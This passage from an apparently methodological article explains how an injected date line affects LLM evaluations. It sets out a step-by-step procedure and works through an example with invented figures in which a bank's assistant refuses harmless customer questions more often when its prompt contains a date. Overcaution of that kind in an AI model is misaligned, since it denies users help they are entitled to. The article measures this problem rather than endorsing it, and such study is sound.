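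A leaderboard can't remove or fix the date for both models if it runs Llama 3.2 3B itself but reaches the other through a server that adds the live date. It could give Llama the server's date, run both models on several days and report each model's average, but the hosted model's score won't be exactly repeatable. It could also report a separate result for Llama with a fixed date, which other researchers could reproduce.

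Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer removing the date to fixing it, whereas Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing it. For fixed-answer questions, which method an evaluator uses matters less than using one and reporting it, since both keep the prompt constant. Fixing is better if deleting the date line would disturb the rest of the prompt, or if the results are meant to apply to a product that includes a date in its prompt. Otherwise, removal is better.

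### A procedure

1. **State the claim.** Write down the behavior, the model, the setup and the range of dates before running anything. "The date affects refusals" is too vague to test. "A 2026 date in our app's prompt raises refusals of harmless questions by more than one point" is specific enough.

2. **Capture the deployed prompt.** A developer can save a complete request from the app, with its tools and settings. An outside evaluator may have only the published part of the prompt and should limit the claim accordingly.

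3. **Render the test prompt and read it.** Look for a missing date or a second one. Then render the prompt for two consecutive days and compare the results. When Zahran and colleagues did this, the two prompts differed by exactly one token (a word or piece of a word). If the prompts are identical, the new date isn't reaching the model. If they differ elsewhere, something else is changing too.

4. **Set the date in one place.** Both Llama templates accept a date through a setting called `date_string`. For Granite and Mistral, copy the default system message and change only the date. For other models, edit the template. Inspect accepts an edited template. With vLLM, a program that runs open models, it can also send the exact token numbers of a prompt prepared elsewhere. The log then shows whatever text the evaluator supplied alongside those numbers, so that text should be the full prompt.

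5. **Run the two-by-two comparison.** Test the bare prompt and the deployed prompt, each with and without the date. Use the same questions in all four cells.

6. **Add more dates and controls.** Test at least four dates, and repeat one of them on another day with the questions in a different order. Also replace the date with an unrelated line of similar length. Turn off any feature that reuses saved answers, because a rerun that reads the old answers will match perfectly and prove nothing. Inspect's log records whether an answer came from such a cache.

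7. **Save everything.** Keep the rendered prompts, answers, model version, software versions and batch settings. For the date, record where it came from and its time zone as well as the day, as the tianpan.co post recommends.

When Inspect reaches a model through custom code, it can store the raw request only if that code returns it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model APIs*.

### A worked example

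Suppose a bank's assistant uses an open model running on the bank's own machines, so the bank controls the whole prompt. Customers complain that the assistant refuses to answer ordinary questions, and staff suspect that the date line in the app's prompt is the cause. The bank collects 1,000 harmless questions whose answers don't depend on the date. It decides in advance that a change of one percentage point in the refusal rate, or ten refusals, would matter. The figures below are invented.

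| Line in the prompt | Refusals, bare prompt | Refusals, app's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No date | 30 | 40 |
| 9 January 2026 | 33 | 62 |
| 22 April 2026 | 28 | 58 |
| 14 July 2026 | 32 | 66 |
| 30 October 2026 | 31 | 70 |
| 14 July 2026, repeated on another day | 33 | 65 |
| The name of a city instead of a date | 31 | 44 |

The app's prompt produces an average of 64 refusals over the four dates, leaving out the repeat, which is 2.4 points more than without a date. To find the uncertainty, the bank takes the share of the four dates on which the model refused each question, then subtracts 1 if the model refused that question without a date.

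| Answer without a date | Refused on | Questions | Change for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 4 dates | 28 | 0 |
| Refused | 2 dates | 8 | −0.5 |
| Refused | 0 dates | 4 | −1 |
| Answered | 4 dates | 20 | +1 |
| Answered | 2 dates | 18 | +0.5 |
| Answered | 1 date | 12 | +0.25 |
| Answered | 0 dates | 910 | 0 |

The changes add up to 24, which is 0.024 per question. Their squares add up to 31.25, or 0.03125 per question. The standard error is therefore

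√((0.03125 − 0.024²)/1,000) ≈ 0.0055

or 0.55 points, and the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.5 points.

The bank wrote its decision rule before the test:

- If the whole interval is above 1 point, the date raises refusals enough to matter.
- If the whole interval is between −1 and 1, any effect is too small to matter.
- If the whole interval is below −1, the date lowers refusals enough to matter.
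- In any other case, the result is unresolved and the bank needs more questions.
- If the repeated date or the city line changes refusals by a point or more, the bank has to explain that before blaming the date.

The app's result meets the first condition. Repeating the run changed the total by only 0.1 points, and adding the city line changed it by 0.4, so neither noise nor the mere addition of a line explains the result well. The interval covers uncertainty about the questions but not about other dates. Still, all four dates raised refusals by at least 1.8 points, so most dates in 2026 probably would too.

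With the bare prompt, the average increase is 0.1 points. If the answers to individual questions give a standard error of 0.25 points, the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6, and any effect of the date with that prompt is too small to matter. The date therefore seems to raise refusals only in combination with something else in the app's prompt. The bank can look for that other element by removing the app's other instructions one at a time.

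The test takes 14,000 requests, since the model answers 1,000 questions in each of 14 conditions. A test with 100 questions would have been cheaper, but with the same proportions the app's interval would have run from −1.0 to 5.8 points, and the bank couldn't have told a harmless date line from a serious problem.

The bank could report its result like this:

> With the app's full prompt, the model refused an average of 6.4% of 1,000 harmless questions over four dates in 2026 (5.8% to 7.0%) and 4.0% without a date. The refusal rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with a date (95% interval 1.3 to 3.5). We provide the rendered prompts, model and software versions, and all answers.

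An ordinary benchmark paper needs much less detail. A sentence such as "We set the template's date to 14 July 2026 for every model" would give readers more information about the date than any of the 16 papers did.

### When the provider controls the date

If a provider's server adds the live date and an evaluator can't remove or change it, adding a second date line would only create a conflict. For questions with fixed answers, the simplest approach is to add no date and alternate between conditions within a single day in the server's time zone.

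Comparisons across months are riskier because the model may change along with the date. According to Inspect's documentation, DeepSeek retired the name `deepseek-v4-flash` on 10 September 2026 and has since answered requests for it with a newer model, V4.1 Flash. Someone who used the old name in August and October would have tested two models on two dates. If the older model is still available, the evaluator should rerun it alongside the newer one instead of relying on its old score.

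Some tests depend on a particular date. The scheduling test in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* used search results saved for 6 February 2026, a Friday. An evaluator running such a test on Friday 13 February could add seven days to every date in the saved results and the answer key. Moving dates by whole weeks keeps the weekdays the same. This works for a list of free appointments, but not for news stories or public holidays, whose dates are fixed.

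Otherwise, the evaluator can tell the model which date to use and first ask a few questions to check whether it does. In the forum test, GPT-5 mini did not use the date it was told to use. Failing this check doesn't show that a model is bad at scheduling, so the evaluator should report that the test couldn't be run properly instead of giving the model a low score.

The evaluator can also ask the provider what its server added. Inspect saves the ID that many providers give each request, so the evaluator can ask about a specific call. If the provider doesn't answer, the evaluator can still report the time of the run and that the provider controlled the date, for example "Live date set by the provider, 3 to 9 December 2025, UTC". This is less useful than a fixed date, but the next evaluator can see from it why an exact rerun may be impossible.
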